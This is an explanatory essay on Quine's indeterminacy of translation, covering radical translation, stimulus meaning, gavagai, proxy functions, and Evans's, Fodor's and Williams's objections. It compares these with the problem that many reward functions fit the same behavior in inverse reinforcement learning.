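# Quine's indeterminacy of translation and the ambiguity of inferred rewards

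## Translating an unknown language and inferring what someone wants

The indeterminacy of translation is a thesis of the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000). He held that two schemes for translating one language into another can both agree with everything the speakers say, or would say in any circumstances, and yet give conflicting translations of the same sentence. He also held that nothing then makes one scheme right and the other wrong.

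Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants from what it does. The methods represent these wants by a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions. As with translation, the answer is not unique, because many reward functions fit the same behavior.

In both problems, an observer tries to infer from behavior what someone's words mean or what the person wants. More than one answer fits the behavior, and Quine drew a drastic conclusion about meaning from this. Whether we should draw the same conclusion about wants depends on the details of the two problems, which are less alike than they appear in this outline.

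### Radical translation

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. Most translators can rely on similar word forms, as between English and Frisian, or on a common culture and a long tradition of translation, as between the unrelated languages English and Hungarian. Quine's linguist has none of this, and no interpreter. He called the task radical translation. Nobody does it in its pure form, because a chain of interpreters can usually be found, but the pure case shows what the evidence for a translation consists of. The linguist can observe only what the speakers do and what is going on around them.

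Quine was deliberately strict about evidence because he thought philosophy should keep to the standards of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* quotes his demand for evidence "out where observers can jointly observe it", which excludes a speaker's private sense of what she means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* also gives a simpler reason. The linguist begins without knowing what the words mean or what the speakers believe, so she has only their behavior to go on.

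A rabbit runs by, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. He would not learn enough by waiting for more remarks like this. Suppose the language has three sentences that should be translated as "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will volunteer one of them, and the linguist cannot learn from that remark that the speaker would have agreed to the other two. So he has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

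To do that, the linguist needs to recognize assent. Gestures are an unreliable guide, and Quine remarks that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose speakers keep answering the linguist's questions with "Evet" and "Yok", which seem to mean "yes" and "no", but he cannot tell which is which. Quine suggests two tests. The linguist can repeat a speaker's own remark as a question. People mostly agree with what they have just said, so the more frequent answer is probably "yes". He can also respond to the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which one the speaker takes more calmly. These tests are not conclusive, but they give him a working hypothesis that he can revise if later translation goes unusually badly. He makes this guess very early, and it matters a great deal because each later piece of evidence is a record of somebody assenting or dissenting.

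A second trap is that a speaker may assent while a rabbit is in view for reasons unrelated to the rabbit. For example, on a day when someone is away tracking a giraffe, a speaker will assent all day to a sentence that says so, whatever is in front of him. The linguist wants cases where the scene prompts the answer. Under good conditions, he can test for this by asking, suddenly presenting the rabbit after the speaker dissents, and asking again to see whether the speaker now assents.

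### Stimulus meaning and the kinds of sentence

Quine turned that test into a definition. A stimulation belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, if some other stimulation would lead the speaker to dissent from the sentence and this one would then lead the speaker to assent to it. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning. The sentence's stimulus meaning is the pair. Some stimulations belong to neither half, such as a glimpse too poor for the speaker to decide.

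The definition refers to stimulations, such as patterns of light striking the eye, rather than rabbits. A good fake rabbit would therefore prompt the same assent as a real one, and a real rabbit in bad light might prompt none. Each stimulation lasts a little while, up to a limit Quine called the modulus, because a momentary rabbit shape means little without what comes before and after it. The definition also concerns what *would* prompt assent, whether or not it ever occurs. Quine compared this to solubility, since sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. A linguist can't try every stimulation, so he takes samples and generalizes, as any scientist does.

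Quine sorted sentences by how much their stimulus meaning reveals. Speakers assent to or dissent from an occasion sentence, such as "Gavagai", "Red" or "His face is dirty", only in response to the present scene, so they have to look each time. They can repeat an old verdict on a standing sentence without looking again. "The crocuses are out" is a standing sentence that needs a new look about once a year. The difference is one of degree, and for some standing sentences a present stimulation almost never prompts a verdict. Quine gives a rare exception, in which the physicists Michelson and Morley looked into an interferometer and then dissented from the statement that there is ether drift.

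Occasion sentences differ in how much a speaker's response depends on what he already knows. A speaker assents to "Bachelor" on seeing a face because he knows whose face it is, so two speakers with different friends will respond to quite different faces. Responses to "Red" hardly vary from one speaker to the next. "Red" is an observation sentence, which means that its acceptance depends on the present scene and nearly all speakers agree about it. Quine counted "Red" as an observation sentence in a narrow sense of the term, and "Rabbit" and "The tide is out" in a wider one. He thought stimulus meaning was a reasonable stand-in for the meaning of observation sentences.

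The stand-in is imperfect even there. Quine imagined a local fly that hovers near rabbits and that every speaker knows about. When the speakers see the fly above a rustle in the grass, they assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine saw no experiment that could determine whether knowledge of the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or separate knowledge about the countryside. In practice the linguist settles for a close match and attributes small discrepancies to interference.

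The linguist starts with observation sentences but ultimately wants a translation manual, a complete scheme that pairs the sentences of one language with those of another. A language has infinitely many sentences, so the manual cannot be a list. The linguist has to divide the speakers' utterances into recurring pieces, propose an English equivalent or a rule of grammar for each piece, and use these to build translations of whole sentences. Quine called these proposals analytical hypotheses. Matching "Gavagai" with "Lo, a rabbit" as whole sentences does not fix the meaning of the word "gavagai", which might stand for rabbits or for parts of them. And most sentences, such as those about ancestors or the causes of illness, have no present scene that would settle their translation, so for them the manual depends on the analytical hypotheses alone.

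### Inferring a reward function

Now suppose that the observer understands the language perfectly well and is trying to infer what a woman named Nora wants. She has cake and fruit in the house, and each evening she eats the cake.

IRL expresses such a question in a standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains this form for readers in both economics and computer science. *States* are the situations an agent can be in. Nora has two, because on a given evening she feels either well or sluggish. *Actions* are what the agent can choose, here cake or fruit. *Transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In this example, fruit always leaves her well the next evening, and cake leaves her sluggish half the time.

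A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Nora's policy is to choose cake both when she is well and when she is sluggish. Like stimulus meaning, a policy describes what someone would do, including in situations that may never come up, as well as what she has done.

The *reward function*, written $r(s,a)$, assigns a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Last comes the *discount factor*, a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward tomorrow is worth nine-tenths of the same reward today, and one the day after is worth 0.81 of it. Write $r_0$ for tonight's reward, $r_1$ for tomorrow's, and so on. The value of following policy $\pi$ from a given state is then the expected discounted total

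$$E\left[r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \cdots\right].$$

An *optimal policy* is one that makes this total as large as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for an optimal policy, while IRL starts from an observed policy and looks for reward functions that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard statement in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described the whole set of such reward functions.

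For Nora the set is large. Here are three members:

| State and action | Taste only | Taste and comfort | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, cake | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Well, fruit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sluggish, cake | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sluggish, fruit | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Under the first, Nora cares only about taste. Cake every evening is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30, while fruit every evening is worth 10. Under the second, she also hates feeling sluggish, and each sluggish evening subtracts 3. Cake is still better, because it brings 3 tonight and an expected loss of 0.9 × ½ × 3 = 1.35 tomorrow, for a net 1.65, while fruit brings 1. Under the third, she cares about nothing, so every policy ties for best, including eating cake. This last case is a standard one in the field. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the all-zero reward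 as one of the many that can explain the same behavior.

The problem is general because a policy has one fewer number per state than a reward function, however many states and actions there are. A reward function for Nora has four numbers. Her policy, even if it involves chance, has two: the probability that she takes cake when she is well and the probability that she takes it when she is sluggish.

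All of this assumes that Nora picks the option that best gets her what she wants, and people often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat the way wants lead to behavior as a second unknown, which they call the planner. The planner is a map $p$ from reward functions to policies, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ form a decomposition of the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

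One planner always finds the optimal policy. Another is noisy and takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Nora had the taste-only reward and this noisy planner, she would eat cake on about seven evenings in eight. Maximum causal entropy IRL assumes this kind of noisy choice, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of the problem at the time. Other planners are systematically biased. Perhaps Nora would rather be the sort of person who eats fruit, but her resolve fails every evening at eight o'clock. That combination of reward and planner also leads her to eat cake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, with no assumption about the planner, behavior rules out no reward function.

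### Why not just copy the behavior?

An engineer who wants a machine to act as Nora does could skip inferring her reward and train the machine to copy her policy directly. Engineers do this and call it behavior cloning. Its main weakness, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that small errors carry the robot into situations that the human demonstrator seldom or never met, where it has nothing good to copy and makes bigger errors.

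A reward function can still guide action in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the bakery changes its recipe and the cake now leaves Nora sluggish every time. A kitchen robot that had copied her policy would keep serving cake, but one that had learned the taste-and-comfort reward would recalculate, getting 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 for cake and 1 for fruit, and serve fruit. Ng and Russell had this sort of thing in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine meant to outdo its human teachers needs to know what they were aiming at, because a copy of their policy would carry over their mistakes.

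The idea has had practical success. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that route recommendations based on the result improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have long used a method close to IRL, called dynamic discrete choice, to predict how people would respond to untried policies. One team inferred Danish drivers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then calculated what they would do under a lower one.

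But the choice among rival rewards matters to anyone who wants to use an inferred reward. In the recipe example, a robot that had learned the taste-only reward would keep serving cake, and that reward fitted Nora's past evenings just as well as its rivals.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When several answers fit the evidence, two different things can be wrong. The philosopher Christian List distinguishes them in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002). He borrows the distinction from the debate over Quine to ask whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's, but his definitions are general.

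A set of statements recording the evidence determines a theory if it logically implies the theory. The evidence *underdetermines* the theory if it is consistent with the theory but does not imply it. In that case, at least one rival theory is also consistent with the evidence and contradicts the first. List calls underdetermination a purely logical concept because it depends only on implication and consistency between sentences.

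*Indeterminacy* is stronger than underdetermination, and List calls it metaphysical. It requires both that the evidence underdetermine the rival theories and that there be "no independent fact of the matter" as to which of them is true. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, no surviving evidence shows how many birds were on the roof of Harvard's library on some morning in 1750, but there was a number. Likewise, on List's reading of Quine, the evidence underdetermines physical theories without making them indeterminate. Translation, for Quine, is both underdetermined and indeterminate.

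In Nora's case, the evidence is a record of her eating cake every evening. A theory consists of a reward function, a planner and the transitions. Two theories share a planner that always finds the optimal policy, but one has the reward "taste only" and the other "taste and comfort". Both imply that she eats cake every evening, so the record underdetermines the choice between them. The same planner with an all-zero reward is a weaker rival. It is consistent with everything Nora has done but gives no reason to expect the cake, so it is not *adequate* in List's sense, which requires a theory to imply the evidence.

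More evidence would remove some of this ambiguity. If the recipe changed and Nora switched to fruit, that would count against the taste-only theory. Other rival theories are harder to rule out. A Nora who likes cake and always does what is best by her own reward function would act the same in every situation as a Nora whose rewards are exactly reversed and who always does what is worst by hers. Quine's thesis was about cases of this second sort, in which the observer has all the evidence that behavior could supply and rival answers still fit it. When many reward functions fit all of a person's possible behavior, is one of them still the true one?

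## Gavagai and the inscrutability of reference

Quine gave two arguments for the indeterminacy of translation. The simpler one, which philosophers call the argument from below, starts from the reference of a single word. It concludes that nothing settles which objects a word refers to, even after a translator has matched whole sentences. This is known as the inscrutability of reference. Quine set out the argument in *Word and Object* and returned to it in "Ontological Relativity" (1968).

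### What "gavagai" could stand for

The linguist now has good evidence that the sentences "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, apart from small discrepancies like the one over the fly. So he writes in his dictionary that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Quine denied that the evidence supports this entry.

Suppose that "gavagai" refers instead to undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet still on the rabbit. A rabbit is in view exactly when some undetached part of one is, so a sentence reporting undetached rabbit parts would prompt assent on the same occasions as "Lo, a rabbit." The same holds if "gavagai" refers to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, such as the rabbit during the first second after noon, because anyone who sees a rabbit sees a stage of one. Quine also suggested, more strangely, that "gavagai" might name the single scattered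 object made up of all the world's rabbits, or rabbithood, a property present wherever a rabbit is. The stimulus meaning is the same in every case.

Perhaps no part of "Gavagai" refers to anything. A translator can put "for the sake of" into a language that has no word for "sake", and similarly a speaker can report that a rabbit is there using a sentence that contains no word for rabbits.

The linguist takes "gavagai" to refer to rabbits because he assumes that the speakers, like him, have a short word for whole, lasting rabbits and no short word for their parts or stages. This assumption is sensible, but he did not learn it from anyone's assent or dissent. Pointing can't confirm it either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of the rabbit, a stage of it and a place where rabbithood appears.

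### The ear and the foot

To get further, the linguist has to ask about sameness. He points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks in the speaker's language, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" If "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts, the answer should be no, because the ear and the foot are different parts. If it refers to whole rabbits, the answer should be yes. The speaker says yes, which seems to show that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits.

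To ask the question, though, the linguist had to decide which of the speakers' expressions means "is the same as". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Quine's argument, a second linguist could translate that expression as "is part of the same rabbit as". By her manual, the question is whether this rabbit part belongs to the same rabbit as that one. The ear and the foot do, so she also expects a yes. The table shows the expected answers under three manuals.

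| The linguist points to | Whole rabbits, "is the same as" | Parts, "is the same as" | Parts, "is part of the same rabbit as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ear, twice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ear and foot of one rabbit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ears of two rabbits | No | No | No |

The speaker's answer about the ear and the foot rules out the manual in the middle, but the other two agree in every row. The second linguist has changed her translation of one expression to make up for a change in another, and she can do the same for the next test. If the question is whether there is one gavagai in the hutch or two, she translates the counting words so that parts of the same rabbit count as one. A third linguist, who prefers stages, can translate "is the same as" as "is a stage of the same rabbit as", so that his manual gives the right answer when someone asks whether this is the gavagai that was here a minute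 ago.

Quine thought the difficulty was general. In English, articles, pronouns, plural endings, the verb "to be" and the words for identity together show which things a speaker is talking about, and a linguist cannot identify the foreign equivalent of any one of them before the rest. He granted that resemblance is easier to detect. An observer can train even an animal to respond to one sight, then learn which things it treats as alike by seeing what else sets off the response. But resemblance does not settle the ear-and-foot question, which depends on whether something is one and the same thing, because two rabbits can be perfectly alike and still be two.

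In the example of Nora, an observer can make a similar trade by reversing all her rewards and then reversing her planner to compensate.

### Shifting every word at once

Adjustments like the second linguist's deal with one test at a time, and she has no guarantee that she will always find another. Quine had a more general method, which Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls his favorite argument for the thesis. A *proxy function* is a rule $f$ that assigns to each object $x$ a proxy $f(x)$, usually some other object, and never gives two objects the same proxy. A name that referred to $x$ now refers to $f(x)$. In place of each predicate $F$, such as "is a city", we put a predicate $F^*$ that is true of a proxy exactly when $F$ is true of the original:

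$$F^*(f(x)) \iff F(x).$$

Donald Davidson, Quine's best-known student, gave an example in which the proxy of each place is the area 100 miles to its south. (This rule fails near the poles, where another one-to-one rule would have to replace it.) "Rome" then refers to a stretch of the Tyrrhenian Sea. That change alone would make "Rome is a city in Italy" false, but "is a city in Italy" also changes and is now true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The stretch of sea is one of these areas, so the sentence stays true. "Paris is a city in Italy" stays false, because the area 100 miles south of Paris is not 100 miles south of an Italian city.

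Words for relations shift in the same way. In "Caesar died in Rome", Caesar can serve as his own proxy, while "died in" now relates a person to the area 100 miles south of where he died. The truth of "Rome is not in France" depends only on the truth of "Rome is in France", and the truth of a sentence built with "and" or "or" likewise depends only on the truth of the sentences joined. "Some city in Italy has a harbor" is true because of Genoa, among others. On the new scheme it is true because of Genoa's proxy, which satisfies the new predicates exactly because Genoa satisfies the old ones. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so no pattern of assent and dissent can be evidence for one scheme over the other.

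The words for identity don't need retranslating here. No two objects share a proxy, so the proxies of $x$ and $y$ are the same object exactly when $x$ and $y$ are. The second linguist had to adjust those words because a rabbit has many parts.

Quine suggested that the rest of the universe can serve as a proxy for any physical object. On this scheme, the name of the family dog refers to everything in space and time except the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that asking the owner which of the two she means doesn't help, because a translator can reinterpret her answer that she means the dog, along with everything else she says. Quine thought such considerations amounted to a "trivial proof" that reference is indeterminate. Davidson accepted the result and thought it as harmless as having two temperature scales.

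An obvious objection is that that stretch of sea plays no part in anyone's use of the word "Rome". On many theories, a word refers to a thing partly because the thing helps cause people to use the word. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, observes that such a causal requirement would exclude distant proxies but not the alternative readings of "gavagai", because the parts and stages of a rabbit are where the rabbit is, and events involving a rabbit typically involve its stages and parts too. The rabbit example therefore withstands this objection better, but it comes with no general proof that all sentences keep their truth values, and Williams doubts that there could be one. Without a proof, somebody has to check, sentence by sentence, whether the unusual manuals match what speakers say.

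### White feet and rabbit ears

The British philosopher Gareth Evans did this kind of checking in "Identity and Predication" (1975). He tried the plausible manuals and looked for sentences they mistranslate, but he did not claim to rule out every manual that Quine might propose.

Suppose again that "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts. Evans asked what the speakers' word for "white" would then apply to. If it applies to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot is enough to make "There is a white gavagai" true, since the foot is both white and a rabbit part, but speakers would dissent from that sentence. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, it gives the right results for rabbits, but no house is ever white. If it applies to parts of any white thing, it gives the right results for houses, but the brown rabbit again makes the sentence true, because its foot is a white thing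 and its toes are parts of that foot.

For some predicates, the last of these options works well. Richard (1997) describes a scheme for German on which the word for cats refers to undetached cat parts and the word for "runs" is true of undetached parts of things that run. The German for "a cat runs" is then true if and only if an undetached cat part is an undetached part of something that runs, which is the case exactly when a cat runs. "White" differs from "runs" because a cat's foot can be white by itself but does not run by itself.

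Williams answers Evans by letting the meaning of "white" depend on what kind of thing is under discussion. When the topic is rabbits, a part counts as white if all the parts of the same rabbit together have a white outer surface, so the brown rabbit's foot does not count as white. When the topic is houses or feet, the test applies to all the parts of the same house or the same foot instead.

Some philosophers need the same device for reasons unrelated to Quine, which makes it look less like a trick. They hold that ordinary objects are momentary stages. Suppose a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that is millions of years old. The statue and the lump have the same present stage, but we want to say that the statue is 35 years old and the lump is much older. On the stage view, both statements are true because the first concerns earlier stages of the statue and the second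 concerns earlier stages of the clay. Williams's treatment of "white" applies the same method to space instead of time.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor found a harder case in *The Elm and the Expert* (1993). The tip of a rabbit's ear is both an undetached rabbit part and an undetached ear part. So if "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts and the speakers' word for "ear" refers to undetached ear parts, the sentence "Something is both a gavagai and an ear" is true, but no speaker would assent to it. Quine could not easily answer by retranslating "and", because he held that assent and dissent settle its translation. On his view, a word means "and" if it joins short sentences into a compound that people assent to just when they would assent to each sentence separately.

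Williams tries the earlier remedy, so that "gavagai" applies to the tip of the ear only while rabbits are the topic. The troublesome sentence is then true only if the topic changes partway through. This doesn't rule the sentence out, because topics do change partway through sentences. On the stage view, for example, a single object can be both a statue aged 35 years and a piece of clay aged millions, but a listener hears this as true only if the topic changes. Williams imagines someone tugging a rabbit's ear and saying, "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit." We would take this for a pun, but on the rabbit-parts manual it is simply true, and Williams concludes that Fodor's objection remains a serious problem for that manual.

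Others think no such test could decide the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard both side with Quine, because they think a translator can always find alternative translations that fit the new evidence, however complicated or unnatural. For the ear sentence, a translator could reinterpret the expression "something is both" so that the whole sentence means "Some whole rabbit is a whole ear", which is false, as it should be. But her manual would then mention whole rabbits wherever a translation in terms of parts would fail, which would make it hard to say in what sense "gavagai" still refers to parts.

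How much that added complexity matters depends on the role of simplicity. Williams takes Evans to hold that simplicity constrains any theory of what words mean, and that a word should refer to things whose boundaries the speakers pay attention to. By that standard, "rabbit" is clearly the better translation. For Quine, simplicity gives a translator a good practical reason to write "rabbit" but does not make it the correct translation. Each side can apply its own standard consistently, so more sentences about ears will not settle the dispute.

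### Rabbit stages

The rabbit-stage manual is easier to defend. Evans objected that it could not handle the past tense. He considered a rule by which a stage satisfies "was running" if some earlier stage of the same rabbit was a running stage. On this rule, "A rabbit was running" is true only if the rabbit has a stage after the running one. But the sentence can be true of a rabbit that died in mid-stride, whose running stage was its last.

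Richard replied that Evans had overlooked an ambiguity. "The president was a Republican" can mean that the present president used to be a Republican, or that at some past time there was a president who was then a Republican. "A rabbit was running" can also be read the second way, to mean that at some past time there was a running rabbit stage. That is true of the dead rabbit and requires no later stage.

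Fodor thought his ear problem would also arise for stages, because a time slice that includes a rabbit generally includes its ears. Richard replies that this confuses a part with the whole. A stage of an ear is part of a stage of a rabbit, much as a carburetor is part of a car, and nobody infers from this that something is both a car and a carburetor.

Counting seems to pose a harder problem, because a hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday holds infinitely many momentary rabbit stages that day. Williams thinks a follower of Quine can solve it by counting with the relation "is a stage of the same rabbit as". The stages in the hutch then count as one rabbit. If one rabbit occupies the hutch in the morning and another in the afternoon, the stages count as two.

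Williams finds that the stage manual needs one addition. "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" is not true of John at any single instant, because he was never reading all of it at once, so the manual must let such predicates apply relative to a stretch of time. With that change, Williams judges that stages and whole rabbits fit the same patterns of assent and dissent in all but far-fetched contexts.

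One could still escape the problem by denying that rabbit stages exist. Believing that rabbits are lasting objects of some other kind is not enough, because as long as the stages exist too, one must still explain why "rabbit" refers to the lasting objects and not to the stages.

Evans's and Fodor's objections don't work against the one-to-one proxy functions. If "rabbit" is true of everything-but-a-rabbit and "ear" is true of everything-but-an-ear, then the two words are still never true of the same thing, because they never were under the ordinary scheme. So there are certainly alternative reference schemes that fit everything speakers would assent to or dissent from. It remains open whether a scheme must do more than this to be correct.

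### Why Quine saw no hidden fact

So far the argument shows only underdetermination. "Gavagai" might still refer to rabbits, even though no behavior could prove it. Quine did not consider facts about nature indeterminate just because evidence could not settle them, so he needed a reason to treat reference differently.

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds the reason in Quine's view of what a claim about reference is. For Quine, to say that a foreign speaker's "gavagai" refers to rabbits is to adopt a manual that translates it as "rabbit", and a manual is correct if it fits the speakers' observable behavior. If a second manual fits equally well, there is no remaining question about what the word really refers to. Quine thus rejected the tempting assumption that a word is connected to its objects by a natural relation like fatherhood, which either holds between a man and a child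 or does not, whatever the records show.

This step also explains how Quine could say, without contradicting himself, that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. George imagines a man named Smith who speaks English exactly as Quine does. Quine could translate Smith's "rabbit" as "cabbage", with enough changes elsewhere, and Smith could do the same to Quine's. Quine could still insist that his own "rabbit" refers to rabbits because anyone who speaks English accepts "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" as trivial, not because he could consult some private intention. Reference becomes a real question only when someone translates one language into another, or one person's words into another person's.

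But George also says that Quine assumed this view of reference more than he defended it. The proof about proxy functions shows that the truth values of all our sentences leave reference open, but not that nothing else settles it. Someone who thinks that reference is a natural relation, perhaps a causal one, can accept every line of the proof and still hold that "Rome" refers to Rome. To conclude that there is no fact of the matter about reference, Quine also needs his premise that only behavior can make a translation manual right or wrong.

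Even with that premise, people can understand one another. Suppose nothing settles what two neighbors refer to by "Jones" or "is surfing". It may still be settled that whatever one refers to, the other does too. Richard argues that each can then use his own "Jones is surfing" to understand the other's.

Quine later separated this argument from his larger thesis. The rival manuals in the rabbit example disagree about words but agree about every whole sentence. A rabbit is there exactly when undetached rabbit parts are there, so a hunter would find the same animals with either manual. Nora's rival rewards, by contrast, led to different behavior after the recipe changed, with the kitchen robot serving cake under one and fruit under the other. A closer parallel in translation would be two manuals that both fit the speakers' behavior but translate the same sentence differently, one as something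 true and the other as something false. The gavagai argument doesn't provide such a pair. Quine thought such pairs were possible, but he needed a different argument for that, and in some late writings he called the claim a conjecture.

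## Quine's argument that translation has no fact of the matter

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) gave a separate argument that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate. He complained that readers had mistaken the rabbit example for the basis of his thesis and hoped to refute the thesis by solving the example. He wrote that the real basis was "very different, broader and deeper".

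Philosophers call this the argument from above, because it starts with theoretical physics, far from anything a speaker can see, and works down toward ordinary talk. In numbered steps, it runs like this:

1. Observation bears on most sentences only in groups. A single theoretical sentence, taken alone, has almost no observable consequences.
2. Two physical theories, A and B, can contradict each other and still fit every possible observation.
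3. The only test of a translation is the speakers' behavior, and a translation of a foreign physicist's theory passes that test if it gets the observation sentences right.
4. So a translator who believes A can ascribe either A or B to the physicist, and no behavior will count against either choice.
5. If all the physical facts leave a question open, the question has no right answer.
6. So there is no fact of the matter about whether the physicist believes A or B.

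Quine did not number his steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the argument as underdetermination plus physicalism, which are the second and fifth steps here. The other steps connect these two, and many of the argument's difficulties are in those steps.

### Why a single sentence is hard to translate

Stimulus meaning is a poor guide to sentences like "Bachelor", where the response depends on what a speaker already knows. A linguist might try to filter this knowledge out. For example, a speaker who has just seen rabbits nearby might assent to "Gavagai?" after seeing only a movement in the grass. The linguist can discount this by asking other speakers at other times.

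He can't do the same with what all the speakers share, such as knowledge of the rabbit-fly or the ability to understand a bystander who points at a blur and says "Gavagai". In *Translation and Meaning*, the second chapter of *Word and Object*, Quine argued that even a complete view of the community's past would not help. It would show speakers learning about the fly and beginning to assent when they see one, but not whether they had gained a belief about rabbits or slightly changed what "gavagai" means, and Quine thought there was no difference between the two.

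Stimulus meaning is almost useless for translating theoretical sentences, such as Quine's example "Neutrinos lack mass". Hardly any sight or sound would prompt a physicist to change her verdict on that sentence, and the same is true of countless other sentences with quite different meanings. Their stimulus meanings are all nearly empty, so a translator learns almost nothing by matching them. Someone translating "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of a people without physics would have to coin words or give old ones new uses, and would probably apologize that the speakers lacked the concepts.

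The reason is *holism*, the view that most sentences have consequences for experience only in combination with others. The Michelson–Morley experiment is an example. Physicists in the 1880s thought that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, and that the earth was moving through it. An interferometer compares the travel of light along two perpendicular arms, so it should have detected this motion, but it detected none. However, "There is an ether" does not by itself imply that the instrument will detect anything. One also has to assume, among other things, that the arms keep their lengths as they move. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by dropping that assumption and proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, by just enough to hide the effect.

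Quine thought that scientists always have this kind of freedom, because they can keep any sentence despite a contrary result if they change enough of the others. It follows that "There is an ether" has no evidence of its own, so a translator looking for a foreign sentence with the same evidence has nothing to match.

### Theories A and B

Everyone agrees that past observations do not settle physics, since a future one may conflict with it. Past and future observations together do not settle it either, because a conflicting event may go unobserved. Quine made the stronger claim that two theories can contradict each other even if both agree with every true observation sentence about any place and date, whether or not an observer was there.

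Quine gave no example in the 1970 paper, but the later history of the ether supplies a fair one. Albert Einstein's 1905 theory has no ether and no state of true rest. Lorentz continued to believe that an object at rest in the ether is truly at rest, and that motion through the ether shrinks rods and slows clocks by exactly the amounts that make the motion undetectable. Einstein's theory (A) and Lorentz's theory (B) predict the same result for every experiment with moving rods, clocks and light, but they disagree about whether anything is truly at rest.

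Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, points out that two theories can make the same predictions without being equally good. If we add to the theory of relativity an axiom of set theory that no calculation in physics uses, the predictions stay the same, but most scientists would call the enlarged theory worse because part of it is useless. In a serious case of underdetermination, the rival theories must also be equally good by scientific standards such as simplicity and scope, and Bergström suspects that there is often no fact about whether they are. He also quotes Einstein's 1918 remark that any number of systems might in principle be equally justified, but that in practice a single one had always proved clearly superior.

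By that standard, Lorentz's theory is a poor rival to Einstein's. But a theory's quality matters less in translation than in physics. People often believe inferior theories, so a translator can ascribe B to someone without thinking it a good theory.

Quine addressed his argument only to readers who already accepted that such pairs exist, and how far it applies depends on how much underdetermination they accept. A reader who finds underdetermination only in the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine himself thought that observation does not settle even the ordinary traits of ordinary bodies, so he expected indeterminacy in translating talk about them too.

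### What does the foreign physicist believe?

Suppose a translator who accepts Einstein's theory meets a physicist whose language nobody has translated. She matches the observation sentences first. Then the physicist utters a theoretical sentence, and she considers two translation manuals. One translates the sentence as "Some things are truly at rest, but no experiment could show which." The other translates his word for "truly at rest" as "at rest by the standard we have adopted", so the sentence becomes "Some things are at rest by our standard, but no experiment could single out that standard." She believes the first statement is false and the second is true.

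Quine described three ways such a case might turn out. One manual might give shorter and more direct translations, and the translator would prefer it for its simplicity. Both manuals might need such convoluted rules that she ascribes neither theory to the physicist, and decides that the physicist holds a refuted view, a view she can't make out, or no coherent view at all. Quine's argument rests on the third possibility, that both manuals work about equally well, each a little awkward in different places.

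New experiments would not help her then, because A and B predict the same results. Questions would not help either. To ask whether physicists could have adopted another standard of rest, she has to find foreign words for "adopted" and "standard", and someone who favors the other manual will translate both the question and the answer differently. Quine thought she would eventually settle on whichever manual she found first.

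The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a weakness in the claim that both manuals would keep working. A translation must preserve links among sentences as well as links between sentences and stimulations, since accepting one sentence makes a speaker more likely to accept certain others. For example, a physicist who believes in true rest may speculate about what the ether is made of, while one who thinks the standard of rest is a convention may propose changing it for convenience. Each manual has to translate all such remarks sensibly, and the underdetermination of physics doesn't guarantee that two conflicting manuals can.

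Quine never produced two translation manuals that fit everything speakers are disposed to say but conflict with each other. He explained in *Translation and Meaning* that we know each language through a single tradition of translation or the work of one skilled linguist, so producing a rival manual would mean starting again from scratch. This reasonably explains why he had no example, but it gives no reason to believe that one exists.

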